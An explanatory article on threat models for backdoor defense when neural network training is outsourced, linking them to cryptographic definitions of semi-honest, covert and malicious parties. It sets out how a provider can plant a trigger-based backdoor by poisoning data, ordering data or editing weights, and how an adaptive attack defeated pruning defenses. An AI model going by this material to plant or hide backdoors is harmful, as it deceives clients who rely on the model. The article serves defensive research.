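# Untrusted and semi-honest training providers: threat models in backdoor defense

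## Outsourced training and what a threat model must state

Most organizations that want their own neural network lack the hardware to train one, and a common solution is to outsource the training. The organization (the client) sends its data to a third party (the provider), which trains the model and returns it. Large cloud companies sell this as "machine learning as a service". The client avoids the cost of the hardware but cannot see what the provider does between receiving the data and returning the model.

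A dishonest provider can use that gap to plant a backdoor, which is behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern or feature, called the trigger. On all other inputs, the model behaves as the client specified. Researchers have proposed many ways to find or disarm backdoors, and each depends on assumptions about what the provider can do and what the client has available. A threat model states those assumptions explicitly. Without it, a reported detection rate means little, because a method that catches a careless attacker may fail completely against one who controls the whole training run.

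### The exchange between client and provider

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes the outsourced training exchange, and *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) repeats it with small additions.

1. The client picks an architecture (how many layers the network has, how large they are, how they connect) and sends a description of it to the provider, together with labeled training data and the hyperparameters, which are settings of the training run such as the learning rate.
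2. The provider trains the network and returns the weights, the numbers inside the architecture that training adjusts. There may be millions of them.
3. The client measures the model's accuracy on a validation set, a batch of labeled examples that it held back and the provider never saw.
4. If the accuracy reaches a target, the client accepts the model.

In the notation of Gu and colleagues, the client accepts weights Θ′ if A(F_Θ′, D_valid) ≥ a\*, where A is the accuracy of the network F_Θ′ with those weights on the validation set D_valid, and a\* is the target accuracy. The target can come from experience with the task, from a simpler model that the client trains in-house, or from a service contract.

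The client has no correct set of weights to compare the returned weights against. Training is a heuristic search, and as Liu and colleagues point out, even a benign provider may return weights that differ from the theoretical optimum. Unexpected weights therefore do not prove that the provider tampered with the model, and the client has to rely on the accuracy test alone.

### Why the accuracy test misses a backdoor

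Suppose a company that builds sign readers for cars sends 50,000 labeled images of road signs to a training provider. That is close to the size of the German road-sign dataset common in this research, for which *Backdoor Learning*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), lists 34,799 training and 12,630 test images. The company keeps a further 5,000 images to itself and will accept any model that reads at least 95% of them correctly.

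The provider picks 500 images without a speed-limit sign, 1% of the 50,000. It pastes a small yellow square onto each one and changes its label to "speed limit". Then it trains the network exactly as agreed.

Training lowers a sum of errors with one term for each image. In this case, 49,500 terms fall when the network classifies signs correctly, and 500 fall when it answers "speed limit" for an image with a yellow square. Ordinary images have no yellow square, so the two goals barely conflict, and a large network can learn both. Gu and colleagues describe the result as two networks side by side, one that classifies the sign and one that detects the trigger, with a final layer that lets the second override the first. The provider cannot add a second network because the client fixed the architecture, but training on the altered data finds weights that make the original network behave the same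 way.

Suppose that honest training would have given 4,850 correct answers on the 5,000 held-out images (97.0%) and the tampered run gives 4,840 (96.8%). The model passes easily. Even a client who knew the honest figure could not take the ten-image gap as evidence of tampering, because chance alone moves a score on 5,000 images by about a quarter of a percentage point. Yet if someone pastes yellow squares onto 1,000 new images of other signs, the model labels 950 of them "speed limit".

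Those two results are the field's basic measures. Clean accuracy, here 96.8%, is the share of inputs without a trigger that the model gets right. Attack success rate, here 95%, is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2022) excludes images of the target class from the attack success rate, because a model that reads a speed-limit sign as a speed-limit sign gives no evidence of a backdoor.

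The formula for attack success rate varies, which matters when comparing papers. When the attacker wants any wrong answer rather than a particular one, Liu and colleagues compute success as one minus the ratio of triggered accuracy to clean accuracy. Their reproduction of the road-sign attack had 85% clean accuracy and a 99.2% success rate, which implies the model still classified about 0.7% of the triggered signs correctly.

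The outcome figures for the sign company are invented, but a poisoning rate of 1% looks reasonable, if slightly low, against the results Guo and colleagues collect. An attack on handwritten digits reached 99.2% success with 1.4% of the training data poisoned, while clean accuracy fell from 97.97% to 97.72%. An attack on face recognition passed 90% success with roughly 0.01% poisoned. On the German road signs, a nearly invisible trigger needed between 1.7% and 4.7% to reach about 90%, though a bright yellow square is presumably easier to learn. The benchmark *BackdoorBench* (2024) also includes 1% among its five standard ratios, which range from 0.1% to 10%. Early experiments poisoned a much larger share of the data. For their road-sign attack, Liu and colleagues added a triggered copy of every training image, so half of the final set was poisoned.

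Gu and colleagues ran the original version on 8,612 images of U.S. signs, with three triggers the size of a sticky note.

| Model | Average clean accuracy | Clean accuracy on speed-limit signs | Triggered stop signs read as speed-limit signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb image | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower image | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

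The model with the flower backdoor scored slightly higher on average than the honestly trained one. The researchers also stuck a yellow note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and a backdoored model classified the sign as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

Setting an accuracy target for each class of sign would give a client only limited protection. With the bomb trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs (third column) fell by 12 points, and a client with such a target might have rejected that model. But the flower model lost under four points on the same class, and a client without an honestly trained model for comparison cannot know that 88.3% was attainable.

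The client cannot realistically find the trigger by pasting stickers onto its own images, because it would have to guess the shape, color and position. In the 28-by-28-pixel digit images that Gu and colleagues used in their first experiment, there are more than 15 billion ways to choose just four pixels. Any practical detector therefore needs a better way to search or a different kind of evidence.

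### Where the word "untrusted" came from

Earlier research on poisoned training data usually let the attacker control a fixed share of the data but not the training algorithm. Gu and colleagues argued that this suited models people could afford to train themselves. Deep networks were expensive to train, so people outsourced the work. Two days before a major conference deadline in 2017, for example, the price of one large cloud machine reached its cap of $144 an hour. Whoever runs the training can do more than add bad examples, so Gu and colleagues let the attacker change the data, labels and training settings, or even write the weights by hand. The returned weights only had to fit the client's architecture and pass the accuracy test.

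Their client "does not fully trust the trainer". A year later Liu and colleagues wrote of an "untrusted third-party", and soon said they would call this party the attacker. But "untrusted" means only that the client does not rely on the provider's good behavior, while "attacker" describes what the provider does. An untrusted provider may be honest, and cryptographers use separate terms, such as semi-honest and malicious, for a party's conduct.

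Liu and colleagues also gave a reason for defenses to assume a worst-case attacker. Restricting the attacker makes an attack paper more impressive, because it shows that a weak attacker can succeed. In a defense paper, the same restriction makes the problem easier and the result less useful to a client whose provider isn't restricted in that way.

### Data, platform or model from a third party

Outsourcing is one of three situations that Li and colleagues distinguish in their survey, according to what the client obtains from outside.

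| What comes from outside | What the attacker can alter | What the client still controls |
|---|---|---|
| A dataset | The training data | The data, the training run, the model and the handling of inputs in use |
| A training platform | The training data and the training procedure | The returned model and the handling of inputs in use |
| A finished model | The data, the procedure and the model, including its architecture | The handling of inputs in use, and the model if the client has its files |

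In the first situation, a data-poisoning attacker can plant images but has no control over the training run. If the sign company had downloaded its 50,000 images and trained the network itself, it could have looked through them and found 500 signs with yellow squares and wrong labels. Guo and colleagues therefore expect such attackers to hide the trigger and, in most cases, to leave the labels correct.

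A provider does not need to take such care, because it is a training-controlling attacker and the altered images exist only on its own machines. If the company inspects its copy of the 50,000 images, it will find nothing wrong, because that copy is unaltered.

A client who downloads a finished model has less control than one who outsources training, because the client did not choose the data or the architecture. The client also often adapts the model to a new task. Gu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor survives this adaptation. They took a network with a backdoor for U.S. traffic signs and retrained its last layers on clean Swedish signs. The new model classified 74.9% of clean signs and 61.6% of triggered signs correctly. When they multiplied the weights feeding the trigger-detecting neurons by 20 before release, these figures fell to 68.3% and 45.1%. The backdoor survived retraining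 in a weakened form, and the attacker could restore some of its strength by accepting lower accuracy on clean signs.

Li and colleagues point out that the attacker gains control and the client loses it from the first situation to the third. An attack designed for an earlier situation therefore also works in a later one, while a defense designed for a later situation also works in an earlier one. This rule considers only control, not access to clean data. A client who outsources training usually has good data of its own, but someone who downloads a model may have none, so a defense that needs clean images can be easy to run in one case and impossible in the other.

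Sources disagree on what an outsourced provider can do. Li and colleagues say that it cannot change the architecture, since the client would notice. The U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), describes backdoors built into the architecture and lists outsourced training as a setting where they apply. Guo and colleagues describe outsourcing as "full control" but exclude attackers who edit the weights directly, as a less common case, while Gu and colleagues include such attackers.

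The first disagreement depends on whether the client compares the returned network with its own specification. This comparison takes little effort and can rule out a changed architecture. But the client has nothing to compare the weights with, so there is no good reason to exclude hand-edited weights from a threat model for outsourcing.

### The questions to answer

The federal taxonomy provides terms for the attacker's goals, which it sorts into breaking a system's availability, violating its integrity (making it give wrong outputs that suit the attacker) and compromising privacy. A backdoor is an integrity violation. A provider that only wants to study the client's images has a privacy goal, and scanning the returned model for backdoors will not expose that goal.

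Vassilev and colleagues list six attacker capabilities: control of training data, model parameters, test inputs and source code, the ability to query the model, and a "label limit", which marks whether the attacker can choose the labels of poisoned examples. The sign company's provider controls the training data, parameters and code, and can choose the labels. It still needs some control of test inputs, because someone has to put a yellow square on a real sign to trigger the backdoor. According to the taxonomy, backdoor attacks are the only kind in the literature that need control both in training and in use.

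A threat model must also state what the attacker knows. The taxonomy runs from black-box attackers, who know almost nothing about the system, through gray-box to white-box attackers, who know all of it. White-box attackers include adaptive attackers, who know the defense and design around it. *Fine-Pruning* shows how much this assumption can affect whether a defense works. Liu and colleagues first removed neurons that stayed inactive on clean images, on the theory that backdoors use those neurons. Attack success fell from 99% to 0% on faces, from 77% to 13% on speech and from 98% to 35% on road signs. They then designed an attack that evaded pruning by putting the clean and backdoor behavior in the same neurons. Adding a little retraining on clean data restored protection in their tests. The client's resources and the attacker's full control of training were the same when pruning was tested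 against each attack, but the second attacker planned for the pruning.

The taxonomy classifies attacks by the type of system, its life-cycle stage, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It has no separate category for the defender, so a threat model for outsourced training has to add four more questions.

- What data does the client have? Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Expose Before You Defend*, assume clean data equal to about 1% of the training set and drawn from the same distribution, and call the matching distribution a standard assumption. For the sign company that means 500 images, and it has 5,000 in reserve.
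- How much of the model can the client see? With white-box access it can read the weights and the activity of single neurons. With black-box access it sees only inputs and outputs. Outsourcing normally gives the first, since the client receives the weights.
- How much computing power does it have? The client outsourced because it had too little, so a defense that amounts to training the model again is no use to it. Vassilev and colleagues note that one family of detectors must first train thousands of example models.
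- Does it have reference models, meaning comparable models that it knows to be clean? This is the hardest of the four to satisfy. A client that could train a full-size one would not need the provider, and a model bought from a second provider raises the same doubts as the first.

### When a defense can act

Defenses also differ in when they act. Before training, a defender can filter poisoned examples out of the data. During training, the defender can limit their effect, for instance by clipping each example's influence and adding noise. After training, the defender can examine the finished model and then reject, prune or retrain it. At run time, the defender can screen each input for a trigger or alter inputs so that a trigger no longer works.

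With outsourced training, the first two stages happen on the provider's machines. A contract may require the provider to filter the data, but a provider that planted the 500 yellow squares is unlikely to remove them, and the client cannot observe the filtering. For this reason, Guo and colleagues limit dataset filtering to cases where the attacker does not run the training. Unless the client can verify the training run, it has to work with the finished model and the inputs that arrive later.

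A client that scans the model before deployment must find the backdoor without having seen the trigger, but it can take days to do so, and a correct alarm comes before any harm. A run-time screen can analyze the triggered image itself, which is a large advantage, but in a moving car it has to decide before the driver reaches the junction.

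## Semi-honest, covert and malicious parties in cryptography

Since the 1980s, cryptographers have studied secure multiparty computation, in which several parties who don't trust each other want to compute a joint result from their private inputs without revealing those inputs to one another.

Suppose two companies that build sign readers want to know which of them has more training images without revealing their counts. Company A has 30,000 images and company B has 47,000. If B sent its count to A, A could compare the two and announce the correct answer, but A would also learn B's exact count when it should learn only that B has more. A better protocol (a fixed set of instructions for what each party computes and sends) would give the same answer and keep the counts private. Cryptographers need a precise definition of "private", and that definition depends on how the parties behave.

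### The semi-honest party

*How To Simulate It* (Lindell, 2017), a tutorial on security proofs, describes a semi-honest party as one that follows the protocol exactly but may study everything it receives and computes. It enters its true input and draws its random numbers honestly. Semi-honest parties are also commonly called "honest-but-curious".

The only danger from such a party is what it can learn from its view. For party 1, the view is (x, r; m₁, …, m_t), where x is its input, r its random numbers and m₁ to m_t the messages it received. A protocol is secure if party 1 could have produced this view by itself, knowing only its own input and its own output. Formally, there must be an efficient algorithm S₁, called a simulator, such that for all inputs x and y

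{S₁(1ⁿ, x, f₁(x, y))} ≡ {view₁(x, y, n)}

and there must be a similar simulator for party 2. Here f₁(x, y) is the output that party 1 is supposed to get. The number n is the security parameter, which sets things like the length of encryption keys, and 1ⁿ is a conventional way of handing n to an algorithm. The sign ≡ stands for computational indistinguishability. It means that no efficient test can tell the simulated view from the real one, except with an advantage that shrinks faster than 1/p(n) for every polynomial p. A separate correctness condition requires the parties to get the right output, again up to a negligible chance of error.

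In the image-count example, the simulator for company A gets the number 30,000 and the answer "B has more". Under the careless protocol, A's real view also contains the number 47,000. The simulator cannot produce that number, because B's count could equally be 31,000 or 90,000, so the protocol fails the test.

The condition doesn't protect information that can be worked out from the output. If the companies had agreed to compute their total of 77,000, A could subtract its own count to find B's, and the protocol would still be secure. Likewise, a trained model is an output, so the guarantee doesn't cover what the model reveals about the training images.

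The formula above is enough when the inputs determine the output, but training is usually randomized because it starts from random weights. For randomized tasks, Lindell adds both parties' outputs to each side of the comparison. In his example, two parties pool their data and should each receive an independent random sample, but a faulty protocol gives both the same one. Each party's view correctly contains one random sample, so the flaw, that each party knows what the other received, shows up only when views and outputs are compared jointly.

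Lindell calls the semi-honest party a very weak adversary, and some tasks become trivial if every party is semi-honest. One party can toss a fair coin and report the result, and a prover can prove a claim by saying that it is true. By the same logic, a semi-honest provider's word would be enough to prove that it trained a model as agreed.

A single deviation from the protocol can break this kind of security. Lindell's main example is oblivious transfer, where a sender holds two bits and a receiver learns one of them without the sender finding out which.

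1. The sender publishes a function that anyone can compute but only the sender, who has a secret key, can reverse.
2. The receiver sends back two values. For the bit it wants, it picks a number and applies the function to it. For the other bit, it draws a value directly, so it doesn't know which number the function would turn into that value.
3. The sender reverses both values and uses the results to mask its two bits.
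4. The receiver unmasks the bit whose number it knows. It cannot unmask the other.

A receiver who breaks the rules in step 2 can apply the function to two numbers of its choice and read both bits. The sender cannot detect this, because the two values look equally random either way.

### The malicious party

A malicious party may use any efficient strategy. It can send false messages, stop halfway or lie about its input. Lindell explains why the simulation condition above doesn't work for malicious parties. The simulator starts from the party's input x, but a malicious party may not use x at all. The view also covers only what the party learns, while a malicious party may want to corrupt the result the other side receives.

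The definition therefore compares the protocol with an ideal world, in which an incorruptible third party does the calculation.

1. The honest party sends its input to the trusted party. The malicious party sends its own input, sends a different one of the same length, or aborts.
2. The trusted party computes the results and gives the malicious party its output first.
3. The malicious party tells the trusted party to continue or to stop. The honest party then gets either its output or a notice that the other side aborted.

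The definition allows the last step because, with only two parties, no protocol can in general guarantee that both receive their outputs.

In the real world there is no trusted party, only the protocol π. It securely computes a function f if, for every adversary A that attacks π, there is an adversary S in the ideal world such that

{IDEAL_f,S(x, y, z, n)} ≡ {REAL_π,A(x, y, z, n)}

where z is any background information the adversary has. Each side of the formula contains both what the adversary ends up with and what the honest party outputs. An attacker can thus do no more harm in the real protocol than it could with a trusted party in charge. Since the honest party's output is part of the comparison, the definition protects the correctness of the result as well as the secrecy of the inputs.

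The definition still lets a party replace its input, because even a trusted party could not stop that. If company B claims to have 25,000 images, the trusted party has to use that number, since the true count exists only in B's records. The definition therefore requires the result to be correct for the input B sent. It does prevent B from basing its input on A's. In a sealed-bid auction, for example, a bidder should not be able to set its bid exactly one dollar above a rival's.

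Suppose several companies train a model together under a protocol that is secure against malicious parties, and one of them contributes images with yellow squares and wrong labels. The protocol will correctly train a model on those images, so even the strongest security notion in this section does not rule out data poisoning.

### Between semi-honest and malicious

Cryptographers have defined several intermediate notions, because semi-honest behavior is often too much to hope for and protection against malicious parties is expensive.

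| Party | What it may do besides studying what it sees | Company B in the image-count example |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-honest | Nothing | Enters 47,000 and follows every step |
| Augmented semi-honest | Replace its input at the start | Enters 25,000 and follows every step |
| Semi-malicious | Choose its own random numbers | Follows every step, but picks a convenient encryption key instead of a random one |
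| Covert | Anything, at a stated minimum risk of exposure | Sends false messages and may be found out |
| Malicious | Anything | Sends false messages |

Hazay and Lindell (2010) point out in *A Note on the Relation between the Definitions of Security* that a protocol that is secure against malicious parties is not always secure against semi-honest ones, though one would expect it to be. The augmented semi-honest party exists because of this technicality.

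A protocol can meet the malicious definition of security but fail the semi-honest one. Suppose B should learn whether at least one of two companies, A and B, has had a data leak, and A should learn nothing. In the protocol, A sends its answer to B. If B has had a leak, the result is "yes" whatever A's answer is, so B should learn nothing about A. The protocol fails the semi-honest definition because B sees A's answer anyway. It meets the malicious definition because a malicious B could have learned the same answer in the ideal world by telling the trusted party that it had no leak. The semi-honest simulator cannot change B's input in this way. Hazay and Lindell fix the mismatch by letting the semi-honest party change its input as well.

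*Multiparty Computation with Low Communication, Computation and Interaction via Threshold FHE* (Asharov, Jain and colleagues, 2012) introduced the semi-malicious party. This party follows the protocol but may choose its random numbers freely, in each round after seeing what the honest parties sent in that round. A standard way to secure a semi-honest protocol against malicious parties is to have the parties toss coins jointly, so that nobody controls their own randomness, and then prove at each step that they are following the instructions. Asharov and colleagues used the semi-malicious definition to show that their protocol tolerates badly chosen random numbers. They could therefore skip the joint coin-tossing, which would have added two rounds of messages, and finish in three rounds.

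Goldreich's manuscript *Secure Multi-Party Computation* describes the same kind of upgrade under the heading "Forcing Semi-Honest Behavior". The upgrade's components are coin-tossing, input commitment and authenticated computation. These correspond, in order, to what a semi-honest party does voluntarily, which is to use honest randomness, keep to its input and send the prescribed messages.

Lindell warns that a party who chooses its random numbers non-randomly is no longer semi-honest and may be able to break a protocol completely. This matters for training, where random numbers normally decide the starting weights and the order of the images. A threat model that calls a training provider semi-honest should therefore specify who picks the random numbers, or at least how they are picked.

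### Covert parties and the deterrence factor

Aumann and Lindell (2010) introduced the covert party in *Security Against Covert Adversaries* with business partners and political rivals in mind. Such parties may be willing to cheat, but the embarrassment and bad press would do them too much harm if they were caught.

Aumann and Lindell's guarantee includes a deterrence factor, ε, between 0 and 1. If a party follows a strategy that can successfully cheat with probability p, the honest parties catch it with probability at least ε·p. Cheating means achieving something that would be impossible with a trusted party in charge, so not every deviation from the protocol counts. For example, a party that uses the output of a pseudorandom generator where the protocol asks for truly random numbers is deviating but not cheating.

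This definition replaced two simpler ones. The first called a party covert if its messages were indistinguishable from honest ones. But a party that always sends 1 when it should send a random bit is distinguishable in principle, even though nobody can tell from a single run. The protocol itself must therefore contain checks that expose cheating without accusing honest parties (except with negligible probability). The second required a flat detection rate of ε. A party that behaves honestly in 99% of runs can't be caught in more than 1% of them, so the final definition multiplies the required rate by p.

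The checks can take fairly little computation. In Yao's protocol for two semi-honest parties, one party sends an encrypted version of the calculation, called a garbled circuit, and the other evaluates it. A dishonest sender could garble a different calculation. In the conference version of Aumann and Lindell's paper, the sender prepares two garbled circuits, and the receiver opens one at random to check it and uses the other. A sender who tampers with one circuit has a one-in-two chance of exposure, so ε = 1/2. In the weakest variant, this takes only twice the work of Yao's protocol. With ten circuits, nine of them opened, ε rises to 9/10.

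The journal version gives a general formula,

ε = (1 − 1/ℓ)(1 − 2^(1−m))

where ℓ is the number of garbled circuits and m the number of oblivious transfers for each bit of the receiver's input. The second factor covers an attack on the way the receiver enters its input. Setting both numbers to 3 gives (2/3)(3/4) = 1/2, and setting both to 10 gives about 0.9.

In the ideal world for covert parties, the adversary may ask the trusted party for permission to cheat. With probability ε, the trusted party announces the cheating to everyone. Otherwise, the adversary gets the honest parties' inputs and can choose their outputs. Aumann and Lindell give three versions of the definition. In the two weaker versions, the adversary may learn the private inputs even when it is caught. In the strongest version, an adversary that is caught gains nothing, and as ε approaches 1, this version becomes equivalent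 to security against malicious parties.

Whether a given ε deters a party depends on the stakes. Suppose a party gains G from undetected cheating and loses L if exposed. Under the strongest version, a party that cares only about its average profit will cheat if (1 − ε)G is greater than εL. Deterring it therefore requires L to be at least G when ε = 1/2, but only G/9 when ε = 0.9.

A cloud company that sells training has a reputation to lose, but its fear of scandal protects the client only if something in the arrangement is likely to expose a backdoor. In the covert model, the deterrent comes from the checks in the protocol, which catch cheating with probability ε. The only check in the ordinary exchange between client and provider is the accuracy test, and a model with a backdoor passes it. For backdoors, ε is therefore close to zero in that exchange, and Aumann and Lindell note that their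 definition requires nothing when ε = 0.

### Private training with two servers

One natural use of semi-honest security in machine learning is training a model on data that the trainer must not read. *SecureML* (2017), an early system of this kind by Mohassel and Zhang, has data owners divide their data between two servers that do not collude.

The sign company could use such a system to train a model without showing its images to anyone. It splits every number in its data into two shares and sends one to each server. Suppose a pixel has the value 200 and all arithmetic is modulo 1,000, so only the last three digits count (real systems use a much larger modulus). The company draws a random number, say 731, for server 1 and sends 469 to server 2, because 731 + 469 = 1,200, which is 200 modulo 1,000. Either share alone is a random number between 0 and 999 and carries no information about the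 pixel.

The servers can calculate with these shares. To add two hidden numbers, each server adds the shares it holds. To multiply hidden numbers x and y, the servers need some preparation. They start with shares of two random numbers a and b and of their product c = ab, none of which either server knows. Then they exchange enough information to reveal e = x − a and d = y − b. These differences look random, because a and b are random. Now

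xy = c + e·b + d·a + e·d

and each server can compute a share of the right-hand side from e, d and its shares of a, b and c.

That is enough to train a linear model, because each training step, w ← w − α(x·w − y)x, uses only additions and multiplications. Here w is the vector of weights, x is a training example, y is its label and α is the learning rate. Neural networks also need other operations, such as comparisons. SecureML replaces some of the usual functions with simpler ones and uses garbled circuits for operations that are hard to compute on shares. After training, the servers can send their shares of the weights to the company, which adds them to recover the model.

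During the additions and multiplications, each server receives only random-looking numbers. A simulator can produce the same kind of view by drawing random numbers, which satisfies the simulation condition. This argument covers a single semi-honest server. If the two servers pool their shares, they can read every image, so privacy depends on the assumption that they do not collude.

Suppose server 2 adds 5 to its share of a weight before returning it. If the true weight is 200, with shares 731 and 469, the company receives 731 and 474 and computes 205. Neither the company nor server 1 can tell, because every number from 0 to 999 is a valid share. The images remain secret, but the company gets the wrong model. A semi-honest server would never do this, so a protocol designed for semi-honest servers need not prevent it.

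Some later systems have made private training faster while still assuming semi-honest servers. *Orca* (2024), by Jawalkar and colleagues, for example, runs two-server training on graphics processors.

### Confidentiality, integrity and the word "untrusted"

The altered weight violates integrity because the result differs from what the agreed calculation would have produced. Confidentiality concerns who learns the data. Either can fail without the other. For example, a server that copies the client's images may still return a correctly trained model.

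Semi-honest security is almost entirely about confidentiality. Its definition includes a correctness condition, but this only ensures that the protocol gives the right result when everyone follows it. Aumann and Lindell say the model mainly captures accidental leaks of information and suits parties who essentially trust each other. Two hospitals that want to pool their findings without leaving patient records on each other's machines might reasonably accept it.

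Calling a party "untrusted" doesn't specify whether the doubt is about privacy or correctness. Asharov and colleagues describe a version of their protocol in which an "untrusted" cloud server does the heavy calculation on encrypted inputs. In the semi-honest setting, they trust the server to return the correct result but not to see the data in readable form. In the malicious setting, the same server might return a false result, so they also require it to prove its result correct, using a type of proof that takes much less work to check than the calculation itself.

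A client who outsources training in the ordinary way hands over its images in readable form, so it either trusts the provider with them or doesn't mind who sees them. Its concern is whether the returned weights are the ones that the agreed training would have produced. A guarantee against semi-honest parties doesn't address that concern, because it assumes that the provider carries out the agreed training. Some papers on backdoor detection nevertheless use "semi-honest" for a provider that plants a backdoor. Whether this can fit the cryptographic definition depends on exactly what the protocol requires the provider to do.

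## Can a provider that follows the protocol plant a backdoor?

The obvious answer is no. The argument for it has three premises.

1. A semi-honest provider runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data with honest random numbers.
2. The client's data, code and starting weights contain no backdoor.
3. An honest training run on clean inputs does not give the provider a backdoor of its choosing.

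If all three premises hold, a provider that plants a backdoor must have broken the protocol somewhere, so it isn't semi-honest. This conflicts with *Lie Detector* (2025), a paper on backdoor detection whose "semi-honest" providers "may still covertly manipulate data or models". But each premise depends on conditions that a real outsourcing contract may not meet.

### What the protocol leaves to the provider

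A cryptographic protocol fixes each step, so a semi-honest party has nothing to decide, but a training contract can leave many choices to the provider. Suppose the sign company sends its 50,000 images and an architecture, and asks for a model with at least 95% accuracy. The provider must choose the learning rate, the starting weights, the order of the images and the number of passes through them. It can make these choices maliciously without breaking any instruction.

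In *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025) have the client specify far more: the data, the architecture, the training algorithm, the starting weights and settings such as the learning rate. Some randomness remains from the order of the data, random changes to the images during training, and small numerical differences between machines. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021) reports that an attacker can plant a backdoor by changing only the order in which unaltered data reach the network.

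Whether a provider that does this is semi-honest depends on the client's instructions about the order of the images. If the client asked for a random shuffle, a provider that picks an order has deviated. It is semi-malicious in Asharov and colleagues' terms, because it follows every other instruction but chooses its own random numbers. If the instructions don't mention the order, the provider is free to choose one. The argument then fails, because the provider can plant a backdoor while following the protocol.

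Choosing the seed gives the provider less power than choosing the order of the training data. A seed is the number from which a program generates all its random numbers, and a fixed shuffling routine turns it into an order. There are about 10^213,236 ways to order 50,000 images, and a 32-bit seed can select at most 4.3 billion of them. The provider therefore can't expect any seed to produce an order designed for a particular backdoor. It could still train 20 models with different seeds and return the one whose accidental weaknesses suit it best. How much this helps depends on how much those weaknesses vary between honest runs.

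The client can close most of these gaps by choosing the seed and writing down every setting. This defines what counts as a breach, though it doesn't force the provider to comply.

Goldreich's *Secure Multi-Party Computation* gives a practical reason to expect semi-honest behavior. Altering a program inside complex software may be harder than recording the data that passes through it. This reason is weak for a training provider, which administers the software and can replace a folder of images with a single command.

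### Honest providers with poisoned inputs

Suppose the sign company downloaded its 50,000 images instead of taking them itself, and a stranger had already pasted yellow squares onto 500 of them and changed their labels. The company sends the images to a provider, which trains the network exactly as specified. The returned model still reads signs with yellow squares as speed-limit signs.

Li and colleagues treat third-party data and third-party training platforms as separate scenarios, and in the platform scenario they assume that the user's own data are benign. A real client can face both risks at once. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) is the final report of TrojAI, a U.S. intelligence research program on backdoors. The report describes it as impractical for any single organization to fully vet the public datasets and pre-trained models it uses.

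Starting weights carry the same risk. Jia and colleagues think it realistic for the client to choose them, because fine-tuning a pre-trained model is common. But a client that starts from someone else's model inherits any backdoor in it, and the Swedish road-sign experiment showed that a backdoor can survive retraining, though weakened. Attackers can also hide backdoors in the architecture, software or hardware, but Jia and colleagues leave these out of their threat model.

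Someone other than the provider planted this backdoor, so this doesn't show that an honest provider can plant one. But it does mean that a client who finds a backdoor can't conclude that the provider is dishonest. A scan of the weights may reveal the backdoor but not its source. A check that the provider carried out the agreed training would correctly clear the provider, but the client would still have a backdoored model.

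In one variant, the provider itself published the poisoned images under another name a year earlier, and the sign company happened to download them. The provider then only has to train as agreed to get the backdoor it wanted. It is still semi-honest in the cryptographic sense, because that term covers only what a party does during the protocol. To rule out this attack, the client has to know where its images came from.

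### Triggers that nobody planted

Honest training on clean data can also produce a model with a weakness much like a backdoor. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defines a natural backdoor as a weakness in a normally trained model that one fixed change to the input can exploit. The change must work on most inputs and leave the original class recognizable to a person.

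Researchers examined 56 normally trained models from the internet and found 315 natural backdoors, at least one in every model. In one image classifier, a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, or 0.9% of the image, made the model assign 93.82% of 50,000 test images to the same wrong class. For comparison, a deliberately planted trigger in another model covered 4.6% of the image. In a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, adding the word "tomatoes" flipped the result for 90% of the test reviews.

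*VPN* (2022), a paper on proving that a network has no backdoor, describes four classifiers trained on clean images of handwritten digits. Its method found triggers in two of them, with success rates of 57.3% and 68.2%, lower than in deliberately poisoned models. The same triggers didn't work on the other two, which had a different type of architecture.

Researchers disagree on what to call these weaknesses. Tao and colleagues compare them to ordinary software vulnerabilities, which often come from honest mistakes but are as useful to an attacker as deliberate ones. Reese and colleagues prefer "natural vulnerabilities" to "natural trojans" because "trojan" implies that someone intended to manipulate the model. Tao and colleagues also distinguish natural backdoors from adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that fool a model. They argue that many adversarial attacks compute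 a separate change for each image, whereas a natural backdoor uses one fixed rule for all of them. They concede that natural backdoors resemble "universal" adversarial perturbations, where a single change fools the model on many images.

The provider doesn't choose a natural backdoor's trigger or the wrong answer it causes. Natural backdoors therefore don't refute the premise about honest training, which is only that the provider gets no backdoor of its choosing. They do show that honest training protects the client less than it seems to. A semi-honest party may run any calculation on what it has seen, and a training provider has seen the finished weights, so it can search them for natural triggers without breaking the protocol. The attacker that Tao and colleagues assume needs only the model and a few sample inputs, and the provider has both. It couldn't choose to make a yellow square mean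 "speed limit", but it might find some other patch that makes the model misread stop signs. Anyone else who gets hold of the weights could do the same, so training the model in-house wouldn't remove the risk.

Tao and colleagues identify the composition of the training data as the main cause of natural backdoors. In *MM-BD*, a paper proposing a backdoor detector, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022) describe the extreme case, where nearly all images of a class share a feature and the model can come to treat it as a trigger. They call this an "intrinsic" backdoor, say it is hardly distinguishable from a planted one, and consider ruling out such cases an open problem.

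The problem is hard because a model with a planted backdoor can be identical to one that learned the same backdoor by accident. Suppose the sign company has 500 photographs of no-entry signs, all from a camera that prints a yellow date in the corner. An honestly trained model may learn that a yellow date means "no entry". If the camera had printed nothing and an attacker had added the same dates to the same photographs, the labels would still be correct and the dataset would be identical, so the same training run would produce the same weights.

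A client that scans for backdoors may therefore reject honest work. In the TrojAI program, several teams built detectors and tested them on models that the organizers knew to be clean or poisoned. Reese and colleagues took each team's best detector and found that at least half of the teams had wrongly flagged 126 of the 1,730 clean models in the first twelve rounds, or about 7%. The rate in individual rounds ranged from 1% to 14%.

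Suppose that one in 100 providers plants a backdoor and that a detector with the same 7% false alarm rate catches every backdoor. Out of 100 models, the detector flags the one with the backdoor and about seven clean ones, so only about one in eight flagged models has a backdoor.

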